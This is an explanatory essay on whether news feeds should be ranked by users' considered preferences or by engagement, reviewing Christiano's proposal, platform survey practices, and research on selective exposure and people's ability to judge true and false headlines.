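# Should a news feed follow its users' preferences if they prefer to be told they are right?

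## The proposal to rank feeds by users' judgment, and the objection to it

A news feed is a ranked list of posts and articles that a platform selects for each user. Facebook launched one in 2006, and YouTube's home page works on the same principle. Ranking matters because platforms have far more posts than a user can read. Three Facebook managers, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), write in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* that each user's feed has more than a thousand candidate posts, of which a few hundred appear.

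Platforms have mostly ranked feeds by engagement, meaning what users click on, linger over, reply to and share. An alternative proposal is to rank by what users say, on reflection, they want to see. Critics of this proposal argue that users' judgment is a poor guide, because people would rather hear that they are right than be challenged, and because they cannot reliably tell true from false. If the critics are right, someone may have to correct the feed on users' behalf, which defenders of the proposal call paternalism.

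### How ranking works

Lada and colleagues explain the procedure through an imaginary user, Juan. Since he last logged in, one friend has posted a photo of a dog, another has posted a video of her morning run, and a page he follows has published an article about viewing the Milky Way. The software gathers these and the other new posts from his friends, groups and pages, along with older ones he never scrolled down to. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500. More powerful models then estimate how likely Juan is to like each remaining post, comment on it, share it and so on, using signals such as how recent the post is and how often he has responded to the same friend before. Juan may be more likely to "like" the running video but more likely to comment on the article, so the system combines the estimates into one score per post. It then sorts the posts by score and, finally, breaks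 up runs of the same kind of content.

In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability for this user and this post, and each w is a weight that the platform chooses. Real systems are more elaborate. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the Facebook feed uses more than 100 prediction models, whose influence varies with the person and the type of post. But machine learning supplies only the predictions. People have to decide how much a comment should count relative to a click, which depends on what the feed is for.

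### Revealed preference, stated preference and considered judgment

Suppose a reader, Ruth, sees a story in her feed about an outrageous remark by a politician she dislikes. She clicks, reads to the end and leaves an angry comment. That evening she wishes the feed had never shown her the story.

Ruth's click and comment indicate a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from behavior. If the platform asks her whether the story was worth her time and she says no, her answer is a stated preference. Her considered judgment is what she would say she wanted after adequate information and reflection. She might learn, for instance, that the website had cut the remark out of a sentence with the opposite meaning, or she might add up the hours she spends on such stories in a month. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay on recommender systems, appeal to much the same standard, which is what users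 would want with more information and more time to deliberate. No platform can observe considered judgment directly, but a survey answer is evidence of it, and the quality of that evidence depends on what the platform asks and when.

A user's answer to a survey can differ from the judgment she would make if she knew more about the story. Ruth might have said in the survey that the story was well worth her time, because it supported everything she had said about that politician, and changed her mind only when she heard about the cut.

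What people click on differs from what they say they prefer. According to Thompson (2017), in *Facebook and the Art of the Click*, many people told Facebook in surveys that they liked news stories more than frivolous content, then clicked almost exclusively on baby photos and funny videos. Thompson trusted neither measure, calling stated preferences "often lies" and revealed ones "often sordid". Adam Mosseri, who then oversaw the News Feed, told him that Facebook was most popular when a single feed served both kinds of preference. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the gap among young adults using surveys, interviews and feed-curation exercises.

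*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with reverse-chronological order. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them.

A platform chooses between these kinds of preference by setting the weights in its scoring formula. Suppose Ruth's feed has one slot left and two candidates, the outrage story and a report on her town's school budget. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a click counts 1 and a comment counts 5. The platform also uses past surveys to predict whether she would call each post worth her time.

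| | P(click) | P(comment) | P("worth my time") | Score from clicks and comments | Score with survey answer weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage story | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| School budget report | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

The outrage story scores far higher than the budget report on engagement alone. When the survey prediction is added with a weight of 1, the outrage story still leads, 0.90 to 0.75. The budget report overtakes it only at a weight of about 1.4, so it ranks higher at a weight of 2. A platform can therefore survey its users, use their answers in its ranking, and still show Ruth the story she will regret if it gives those answers too little weight.

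### Christiano's proposal and his forecast

In his December 2016 blog post *Optimizing the news feed*, Paul Christiano proposed ranking feeds by the preferences users would have on reflection. He researches AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. He expected Facebook and similar products to move gradually toward this kind of ranking over the following decade, and thought it would probably be a bad sign if they did not.

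Facebook was already asking some users for their opinions. *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, a Slate article from earlier that year, described a "feed quality panel" that began in 2014 with several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee. The company paid them to review their own feeds every day and write a short paragraph on each story. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, told the magazine that the perfect method would be to ask everyone which stories they wanted to see, but that this was neither possible nor practical. Engineers used the panel to find what the formula missed. They learned, for example, that the time a user spends on a story, relative to other stories in the feed, is a sign of interest even if the user doesn't click on anything.

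A link to Christiano's post on the forum LessWrong (2016) drew 13 comments. One commenter said the proposal went beyond what Facebook was doing in three ways: machine learning would optimize only for users' preferences, not for engagement or advertising revenue; the preferences would be those users hold on reflection; and the system would predict them for each individual, whereas Facebook used surveys in the aggregate. The commenter doubted that a company dependent on advertising would accept the first change, and expected it to keep manual control so that it could override users when it needed to. The commenter also worried that individual prediction would expose Facebook to the charge of creating filter bubbles, feeds in which people see only what they already agree with, and so of undermining democracy.

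When asked about motive, Christiano replied that public image mattered to such companies, that their owners and engineers did not care only about profit, and that the companies would probably lose little advertising revenue. He gave a more than 50% chance that within five years Google or Facebook would run a service that surveyed users in detail about what content to display and explicitly optimized for their answers.

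The five years ran to the end of 2021. In the spring of 2019, Facebook began asking users whether particular posts were worth their time. In May, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that the answers would affect the ranking of links. Facebook extended this to photos and videos in August. To predict which links other users would find worthwhile, the company looked for features that went with a "yes" and combined them with information such as who had posted the link and how much engagement it had received. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *Facebook tweaks News Feed to focus on close friends and relevant links* that the company had surveyed hundreds of thousands of people and found no overall trend in what makes a post worth someone's time. The lack of a trend is a reason to predict each person's answers individually, as the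 proposal required.

YouTube, which Google owns, came closer still. Goodrow (2021), its vice president of engineering, described the method in *On YouTube's recommendation system* three months before the deadline. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It trains a model on those ratings to predict how every other viewer would have rated a video, and keeps some ratings out of the training to check the predictions.

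So the forecast came true if "explicitly optimizes" is read loosely, but not if it means that the answers are the target. Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* announced further survey questions for Facebook in 2021, about which posts people found inspiring and which topics they wanted less of, and confirmed that engagement would remain one of many signals. Meta's description of the feed sorts its main prediction models into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. Clicking, sharing and viewing time are in the top group, and "worth your time" is in the second.

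The surveys also fall short of reflection. Gupta pointed out that people mostly answer them some time after their immediate reaction to a post, so Ruth has her evening to cool down, but nobody tells her before she answers that the quotation was doctored.

Money may not explain the shortfall as clearly as the skeptical commenter supposed. In *Facebook Has a Recipe For Better Social Media*, Lindsay sided with the commenter, arguing that training on surveys had enormous promise if the company would risk a short-term loss. But YouTube took such a loss in 2012, when it added watch time to its ranking and views immediately fell by 20%. By 2026, the conflict between surveys and engagement had also narrowed, at least for short videos. Facebook now asks users of Reels, its short-video feed, to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts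 Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) credits a model trained on the answers with raising engagement and retention as well as satisfaction. The change has been gradual, as Christiano expected, over the decade he allowed for it. But asking whether a video matches users' interests is still some way from asking what they would want on reflection, and Ruth could truthfully answer that an outrage story matches her interests perfectly.

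### The objection

That last possibility is where the commenter's worry about filter bubbles bites. Spelled out, the objection to following users' judgment runs:

1. People prefer confirming content, which supports what they already believe, to challenging content, which counts against it.
2. People judge truth poorly. Their truth discernment, or how much more readily they believe true claims than false ones, is weak.
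3. So a feed that follows their judgment will serve them confirmation and error.
4. Confirmation and error are bad for them, or for others.
5. So someone should correct the feed.

Correcting it here means ranking content against the user's considered judgment. Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims, and the evidence on each is mixed, so each needs to be examined separately. But the argument can fail even if both are true.

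The move to step 3 treats a verdict on a post as a verdict on a feed. Ruth may be bad at spotting doctored quotations and still sincerely want a feed without them, just as someone who cannot tell good wiring from bad wants a house that will not catch fire. A platform that inferred her wishes from her ratings of single stories would build her mistakes into her feed, but it might avoid this if it asked what sort of feed she wanted and found somebody competent to supply it. Considered judgment, by definition, also requires adequate information, which would remove some of the mistakes in step 2 before her judgment counted. The objection is therefore stronger against the surveys platforms run than against the standard Christiano proposed.

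Better information does less to change a preference for confirmation. Ruth could know every relevant fact and still prefer accurate stories that favor her side. Milli and colleagues studied what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated preferences. They found that users would see less angry, partisan and hostile content, but that the ranking might reinforce echo chambers because users favored posts from their own side. This supports half of step 3, but it doesn't support ranking by clicks, which had amplified the hostile posts.

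YouTube already applies something like this whole argument to news and science. Goodrow gave the example of a viewer who reports being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which the company still declines to recommend. Human evaluators follow published guidelines to judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, and a model extends their judgments to the rest of the site. YouTube demotes videos classed as "borderline", whatever their ratings. Yet Goodrow also reported that such videos satisfied only a very small portion of viewers, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style material. If these figures, which come from the company itself, are right, most viewers' judgment already agrees with the correction, and YouTube is overriding only a minority.

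Step 4 conflates two complaints. If Ruth's feed makes her worse informed, that may harm her, or it may harm the people she votes with and argues with. A correction would be for her own good only if she is the one harmed.

The largest gap is between steps 4 and 5. Even if a preference leads to bad results, it follows that someone should override it only if at least three further premises are true.

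One ground for the objection is that the preference is defective, meaning that by some stated standard it should not carry the weight preferences normally do. A football fan who likes good news may read match reports only after a win, and hardly anyone thinks a newspaper should make him read about the defeats. The objector has to explain why Ruth's taste for being told she is right about politics is different, and philosophers offer several competing accounts of what the difference would be.

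Another is that correction works. Showing Ruth challenging stories helps her only if she reads them and comes away better informed, and she may instead scroll past them or hold her existing views more firmly. Whoever corrects the feed also needs a goal that can be written into software. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of technology companies and civil society groups, has noted how hard it is to translate ideas such as credibility and diversity into algorithmic terms, partly because journalists disagree about what those ideas mean.

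The remaining premise is that whoever corrects the feed has the standing to do so. Someone can be right that Ruth's feed misleads her and still have no business rearranging it, just as a neighbor who is right about her diet has no business emptying her fridge. The platforms have taken different views of their own standing. Cox and his colleagues at Facebook tried to keep their editorial judgment out of the feed, and defined what matters to a user as whatever that user would put at the top if given the choice. Goodrow wrote that clicks, likes and survey answers "can be overruled" by YouTube's responsibility to its community and to society.

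## Do people prefer content that confirms their views?

The objection to following users' judgment assumes that people prefer content that confirms their views to content that challenges them. People do tend to choose information that agrees with them, a behavior psychologists have long studied and call selective exposure. But they can do so for several reasons, only some of which count against their judgment.

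Suppose Ruth's feed offers her two articles about a new tax, one from a newspaper that shares her politics and one from a newspaper that doesn't. She opens the friendly one. Her reason might be any of these:

- She enjoys being told she is right.
- She expects the other article to upset her.
- She thinks the friendly newspaper is more reliable.
- The other article sneers at people like her, or deals with a side of the tax that bores her.

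Only the enjoyment clearly reflects a preference for being told one is right. If Ruth avoids the other article because she expects it to upset her, she may be wrong about how much it would. If she trusts the newspaper that confirms her views more, she wants the truth, and evidence could change her mind about where to find it. And if the other article is rude or dull, she might choose a better one from the same newspaper.

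### How strong the preference is

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled several decades of studies. In the usual experiment, people report an attitude, say on abortion, or make a decision, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. They then choose what to read from a list of articles. Typically, half the articles support their position and half contradict it, and the researcher counts how many of each they pick. In one early study, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more to a child's development and then chose a speech to listen to. Most chose the speech that supported their view.

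Across all the studies, people preferred confirming information by 0.36 standard deviations, which Hart and colleagues call a moderate preference. The preference was weaker when the issue had little to do with people's values, when they held their view weakly, and when they were open-minded. Political posts in a news feed often concern values and strong convictions, so the preference may be stronger for them than the average suggests.

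The preference was also weaker in people who were confident of their view, and in people who had just read something that supported it. In one experiment, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract and then read material for or against their decision. When they next chose what else to read, those who had seen only opposing material favored their own side more than those who had seen only supporting material. This looks more like defense against a threat than simple enjoyment of agreement. It also suggests that a post challenging a user's view could make them more eager to find one that confirms it.

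People preferred opposing material when it was useful to them. For example, participants who expected to debate chose more of the other side's arguments. If Ruth had to speak about the tax at a town meeting, she would have a good reason to read the newspaper she disagrees with, though she might only look for something to rebut.

In laboratory studies, people choose from a list that is half for and half against their views, but in daily life they do not start from such a balanced list. A 1965 review, which Hart and colleagues discuss, concluded that selective exposure was strong in natural settings because people's surroundings already contained mostly confirming information. Ruth's friends, the accounts she follows and the town she lives in affect what her feed can show her. A platform that counts her clicks on stories that agree with her will overestimate her preference for them if it ignores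 how few opposing stories she saw.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Munson and Resnick (2010) distinguished "challenge-averse" readers from "diversity-seeking" ones. If a population contains both, some people in it do not prefer confirmation, and a feed that predicts each user's preferences separately can treat the two groups differently.

### A taste for agreement, or trust in one's own side

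Economists have two standard explanations of why people choose news sources that share their politics. Under one of them, readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model a newspaper that receives some data, d, and reports it with a slant, s, so that the published news is n = d + s. A reader whose belief is b then gets

U = u − c·s² − k·(n − b)² − P

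Here u is the basic value of reading the paper and P is its price. The number c measures how much she dislikes slant, and k measures how much she dislikes news that is far from what she believes.

Her preferred slant is k(b − d)/(c + k), which is zero when k is zero. Suppose the data put the state of the economy at 0, she believes it is at 2, and c and k are equal. Her preferred report puts it at 1, halfway between the data and her belief. The newspaper can slant the report without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One is headlined "Recession Fears Grow" and has a picture of a long line for benefits. The other is headlined "Turnaround in Sight" and has a picture of a smiling stock market strategist.

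Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) offer the other explanation, which assumes that readers care only about accuracy. These readers cannot check most stories themselves, so they judge a source partly by whether its reports are plausible. Suppose Ruth thinks it 80% likely that her mayor took a bribe. She finds an unfamiliar website that is equally likely to be careful and always right, or careless and right half the time. If the website reports that the mayor took the bribe, she should raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 62%. If it reports that he didn't, she should lower it to about 29%. This is reasonable, just as it is reasonable for someone who is sure that the Earth is round to think less of a newspaper that calls it flat.

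Both explanations predict that Ruth will read news from her own side, but only the kind of reader Mullainathan and Shleifer describe enjoys being told she is right. The explanations differ in what Ruth would do if she learned that the newspaper unfriendly to her views had the better record for accuracy. She would switch to it if she cared only about accuracy, but if she also enjoyed agreement, she might keep reading her usual paper even though she knew it was less accurate.

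The difference matters to Christiano's proposal because better information would correct misplaced trust in a source but not a taste for agreement. Correcting trust may still take more than a mixed feed. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang model people who learn which sources are accurate by comparing their reports with their own reasoning. In their model, small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in which sources people trust, and people who see diverse sources can disagree about as much as people who see only their own side's. Ruth would probably need outside evidence of each newspaper's record, such as a count of its corrections, because her own sense of which one is right misled her.

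Data on what people read can't show which explanation is correct, because a reader who likes agreement and a reader who trusts her own side behave the same way. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) therefore reports experiments in which the two would behave differently. More than 7,000 American voters took part, including those in follow-up studies. The researchers told participants about a report by the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of legislation. The report found that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which helped the Democrats' case, and eliminate 1.4 million jobs, which helped the Republicans'. *The Boston Herald* had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the job losses. Half the participants learned about the balanced article and half about the slanted one.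 All could then sign up for a weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s economic stories.

A second experiment used a Republican healthcare bill and an article slanted the other way. The table shows the percentage-point change in sign-ups when participants learned of slanted rather than balanced coverage.

| | Slant toward Republicans | Slant toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | +0.5 (not significant) | −5.2 |
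| Biden voters | −8.6 | −2.6 (not significant) |

A little under a fifth of participants signed up when coverage was balanced, so the significant drops amount to about a quarter of demand among Trump voters and nearly half among Biden voters. Both groups recognized that slanted coverage was less accurate, even when it favored their own side. Readers who cared only about accuracy would have signed up less for slant in either direction, while those who cared only about confirmation would have signed up more when the slant favored them. Participants did neither, and Chopra and colleagues estimated from a model fitted to their choices that the two motives were about equally important.

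People do prefer content that confirms their views, but they want accuracy about as much. They tolerate slant toward their own side but don't seek it out. Even this may slightly understate their dislike of such slant, since the results for Biden voters are compatible with a drop of up to six points in response to it. The experiments also used a newspaper few participants had read and tested only the omission of a fact. People may react differently to a favorite outlet or an outright falsehood.

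Participants did not describe themselves as wanting confirmation. When Chopra and colleagues asked them to explain their decisions, those who had learned of balanced coverage often mentioned accuracy. Those who had learned of slanted coverage mentioned it less and gave vaguer reasons. The researchers think this may have helped them keep a good opinion of themselves. A platform that asks users whether they want to be told they are right should expect them to say no.

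### When a rational reader clicks on the other side

A reader who cares only about making good decisions can prefer headlines that contradict her. *Breaking echo chambers with personalized news* (Wu, 2022) shows this with a voter who thinks there is an 80% chance that the left-leaning party is more competent. Half of the news outlets are biased to the left and half to the right. Each outlet always praises its own party when that party is more competent. When its party is less competent, the outlet still praises it three times out of four, and otherwise praises the other party. The voter sees only a headline praising one party, and has to click to find out which outlet wrote the story.

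Clicking on a headline that praises the left leaves her chance of voting correctly at 80%, because she already plans to vote left and nothing she finds could change her mind. But clicking on one that praises the right might help. If a right-biased outlet wrote the story, she learns little and still votes left. If a left-biased outlet wrote it, she knows that the right really is better, because left-biased outlets never praise the right otherwise. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the right is better, and in that case left-biased outlets write a fifth of the stories that praise it. Clicking therefore has a 4% chance of saving her from a wrong vote, which raises her chance of voting correctly from 80% to 84%.

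The same voter behaves differently if she has to subscribe to an outlet instead of clicking on a headline. She then does best with a left-biased outlet, because only its rare praise for the right could change her vote. In Wu's example, subscribing to it gives her an 85% chance of voting correctly, compared with 80% for a right-biased outlet. She gets no pleasure from agreement in either case, but an observer would suspect from her subscriptions that she likes being told she is right, and would suspect the opposite from her clicks.

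A social media feed combines the two situations, since users follow accounts and also click on single posts. Wu thinks the model fits news aggregators such as Google News better than social media, and cites browsing data consistent with this. Opposing news made up about 18% of the political news that people reached through an aggregator, compared with about 2.5% when they went straight to a news site. But people who go straight to a site are probably its loyal readers, which may explain the gap as much as the use of an aggregator does.

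The model depends on the reader having a decision that the news could change. Hart and colleagues likewise found that people preferred opposing information when it served a current goal. When Ruth scrolls through her feed at bedtime, she may have no decision in mind, so the opposing story is not useful to her, but she may still enjoy reading one that agrees with her. Wu accepts that a strong enough taste for confirmation would reverse the result. The model also fits poorly when Ruth clicks on an outrage story about the other party, since she wants to enjoy that party's disgrace and expects to learn nothing that would change her vote.

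### Expecting disagreement to be unpleasant

People may also avoid challenging content because they expect it to make them feel bad. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, found that Hillary Clinton voters overestimated how bad they would feel when watching Donald Trump's inaugural address and when reading statements by Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans both made the same mistake about speeches by senators of the opposing party. They did so because they underestimated how much of the content they would agree with.

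When the researchers corrected these forecasts, selective exposure fell by between 24% and 34%, though most of it remained. The drop is good news for considered judgment, since that part of the avoidance rested on a factual mistake, and adequate information removed it without anyone overriding what people wanted. The result may also carry over badly to a feed ranked by engagement, where opposing posts are likely to be angrier than an ordinary senator's speech, so a user who expects them to be unpleasant could be right.

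Psychologists disagree about why opposing views are unpleasant. Minson and Dorison review three theories. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a fact conflicts with a belief they are committed to. Another is naive realism, the illusion that one sees the world objectively, which makes people who disagree look ignorant or biased. The third is that following an unfamiliar argument takes effort. Minson and Dorison find the strongest evidence for naive realism.

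Researchers most often assume that dissonance explains the preference, but Kiil points out in *Looking for relief* that direct tests of this explanation are very rare and have mostly failed to support it. Hart and colleagues found that people are more selective when their values are at stake. That fits dissonance, but it also fits naive realism, since people may be surest of their own objectivity on the questions they care about most. If naive realism is the main cause, Ruth skips the other side's article because she assumes that anyone who disagrees with her about the tax hasn't understood it, which is closer to misplaced trust than to a love of being right.

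Other people's opinions may also influence what people choose, since follows and shares are often visible. In *The contingent reputational benefits of selective exposure*, Moore, Dorison and Minson found that choosing information with an audience in mind can bring reputational benefits under some conditions. But the people choosing did not realize how much those conditions mattered to observers, so reputation probably explains little of what they choose deliberately.

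### What Twitter users said they wanted

The experiments so far concern newspapers, speeches and lists of articles. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter is closer to the proposal. They asked users about posts from their own feeds, then worked out what a feed built from the answers would contain.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and hid the page so that the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked what emotions each tweet's author expressed, whether the tweet was political, which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to people on the left or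 right, and how it made the user feel. Finally they asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it, and the user could answer "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

Compared with chronological order, engagement ranking raised both the partisanship of tweets and their out-group animosity, meaning hostility from one political side toward the other, by 0.24 standard deviations. Users valued the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. They did not want 22% of the political tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. Engagement ranking therefore made the feed somewhat worse by users' own standards, though they still wanted more than half of the political tweets in both feeds.

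Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets for each user, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they broke ties by taking half a point off any tweet that expressed hostility toward the other side. A hostile tweet that the user wanted scored 0.5, which placed it below wanted tweets that were not hostile but above tweets the user was indifferent to. The table compares all three rankings with chronological order, in standard deviations.

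| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity in tweets | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| How much users wanted the tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences removed most of the partisanship and hostility that engagement ranking had added, though it left slightly more of both than chronological order. It did this mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side barely changed, appearing in 33% of political tweets compared with 34% under engagement ranking.

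This is strong evidence for the objection because it concerns what people say they want. A defender of stated preferences can blame a click on impulse, but it is harder to dismiss an answer that a user gave after reading the tweet and describing its tone, its politics and its effect on her. Compared with chronological order, engagement ranking raised the share of left-leaning users' political tweets that came from the other side from 8% to 16%, and it did not change the share for right-leaning users. On this evidence, a feed that follows users' answers could create a stronger filter bubble than ranking by clicks, which is what people usually worry about.

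The evidence is weaker on why users rejected the other side's tweets. Each user rated only about twenty tweets, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger. Users may have rejected the other side's tweets because they were rude, rather than because they disagreed with them. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil tweets from the other side if a larger pool contained some. A platform could test this, since it has thousands of posts to choose from.

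Users also answered quickly. The whole survey took about half an hour, which leaves a minute or two for each tweet and its questions. Nobody told users whether a tweet was true or asked them to think about what a month of such tweets would do for them, so their considered judgment might differ from these answers in either direction. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The researchers had planned the comparison between engagement-based and chronological order in advance, but not the simulated feeds.

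The variant shows that the feed could follow users' answers just as well with less hostility than the simple ranking gave them. Breaking ties against hostile tweets cut the share of political tweets that were hostile to the user's opponents by about half, to 17%, and users wanted the resulting tweets just as much. This was possible because users had said yes to nearly two-thirds of the tweets they rated, so there were often more wanted tweets than places in the feed. The three possible answers can't show whether a user wanted some of those tweets more than others, so Ruth might still miss the insults even though she loses nothing by the only measure the platform has.

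According to Milli and colleagues, earlier work on Facebook by Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) found the opposite when people's own group was defined by race or religion instead of politics. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Agan and colleagues explained this by saying that people favor their own group by reflex and do so less when they stop to think. Milli and colleagues suggest that political preferences may differ because people also hold them deliberately.

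Ruth might be more comfortable with a feed that leaves out political opponents than with one that leaves out people of another religion or race. People of another religion or race need not disagree with her about anything in the news, so if she noticed that her feed left them out, she would have no argument for it and might be embarrassed. Political opponents do disagree with her, and she thinks they are mistaken, so she can defend leaving them out as a way to avoid error, much as she would defend leaving out an astrologer. This contrast is equally consistent with misplaced trust and a desire for vindication.

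### What people want from a whole feed

The Twitter users judged one tweet at a time, but Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a whole feed. In a survey with a mock social media feed, participants often engaged with posts from unreliable sources although they said they wanted reliable ones. In interviews, 20 of them then built an ideal feed for an imaginary user. They prioritized accuracy and diversity, balancing these against what the user would find relevant and entertaining. Their feeds drew on more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximize engagement, and they found their own feeds more satisfying.

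Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what the objection predicts, since people who thought about a feed as a whole asked for variety. But the study had only 20 participants, and the researchers had deliberately excluded anyone whose behavior already matched their stated preferences. A larger problem is that participants were choosing for an imaginary user. The researchers designed the task this way to reduce the pressure on participants to make themselves look good, but it also removed the temptation to choose content that agreed with them, because someone else's feed would be unlikely to make them feel vindicated. Ruth might well recommend a varied mix of newspapers to the imaginary user and still keep reading her own.

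## Can people tell what is true?

The objection's other empirical claim is that people judge truth poorly. Researchers usually test this by showing people real headlines, some true and some false, and asking how accurate each one is.

People's answers depend on both their truth discernment, which is their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and their separate tendency to believe or doubt headlines in general. Someone who believes every headline will judge all the true ones correctly but show no discernment. The same is true of someone who doubts every headline and so rejects all the false ones.

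### Counting both kinds of mistake

In an invented example, Ruth sees 100 headlines, 90 of which are true. She accepts 70% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, so her discernment, the difference between those rates, is 40 percentage points.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 true headlines | 63 | 27 |
| 10 false headlines | 3 | 7 |

About 95% of the headlines Ruth accepts are true (63 of 66), compared with 90% of those in the feed. But she also rejects 27 true headlines. She misjudges 30% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, so she isn't biased toward doubt. She makes nine times as many mistakes about true headlines as about false ones because she sees nine times as many true ones.

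A policy aimed only at false belief could correct at most 3 of her 30 mistakes, and it might add others. If a campaign against fake news made her 10 points less likely to accept any headline, she would believe two false headlines instead of three, but only 54 true ones instead of 63. Her discernment would still be 40 points. A researcher who measured only belief in false headlines would report that the campaign had cut it by a third.

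The count gives every mistake the same weight, although some do more harm than others. Believing that a safe vaccine is deadly could do more harm than doubting nine accurate reports about the school budget. The result also depends on how much of the feed is true. If half the headlines were false, Ruth would accept 35 true ones and 15 false ones, so only 70% of what she believed would be true.

### How well people judge headlines

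*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a true headline picked at random would get a higher rating than a false one nearly four times out of five. In the 22 papers for which individual answers were available, 80% of participants rated true headlines higher on average, and about 12% rated false headlines higher.

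When people erred, they leaned toward doubt. Pfänder and Altay found that ratings of true news fell short of the highest score by more than ratings of false news exceeded the lowest, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. True news also makes up most of what people read, so they argue that rejecting it may reduce the accuracy of people's beliefs more than accepting false news does. A second meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, covers 256,337 choices by 11,561 Americans and likewise separates the ability to tell true news from false from the tendency to answer "true" or "false".

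In 14 of the papers, researchers had sorted headlines by whether they suited the participant's politics. Participants told true headlines from false ones about equally well for both kinds, but they believed headlines that favored their own side more readily. They were too skeptical of headlines that favored the other side, by 0.58 standard deviations. For headlines that favored their own side, the estimate leaned slightly toward gullibility (0.20) but was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

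Ruth's politics would therefore mislead her mainly by making her doubt true stories that embarrass her party. Removing false stories that flatter the party wouldn't correct that mistake. If she says in a platform's survey that a story from the other side wasn't worth her time, she may say so because she wrongly thought it was false.

There are two reasons to expect people to do worse in a real feed than in these studies. Asking people whether a headline is accurate makes them think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling. This matters less for Christiano's proposal, which involves asking people questions, than for ranking by clicks. The more serious problem is that most of the studies took their false headlines from fact-checking websites such as Snopes. Three papers instead used headlines collected from news outlets as they appeared, which both participants and fact-checkers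 or researchers judged soon afterward. Their 10,170 American participants showed lower discernment and leaned toward believing too much. A feed consists largely of fresh stories, so these three papers may be a better guide to it than the other 64.

### Looking a story up

If Ruth is unsure about a new story, the usual advice is to search for it online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They picked the most popular articles of the day from mainstream and low-quality outlets and had a panel of professional fact-checkers judge them. They then asked Americans whether each article was true, with or without encouragement to search. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share who answered "true".

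| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fresh articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Fresh articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. The articles from experiment 2, months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Fresh articles, separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

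In every experiment, searching increased belief in false articles. In experiment 2, nearly 18% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while about 6% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

The last column makes the finding less alarming. In experiments 1 and 5, searching increased belief in true articles even more than in false ones, so people became more trusting but no less discerning. If Ruth looked up all 100 of her headlines and the effects of experiment 1 applied to her, she would accept six or seven more true ones and perhaps one more false one. If the effects of the other three experiments applied, she would become less discerning, though asking people the same question twice may itself change their answers. Ruth is also more likely to look up stories she finds suspicious, which may be false more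 often than the rest.

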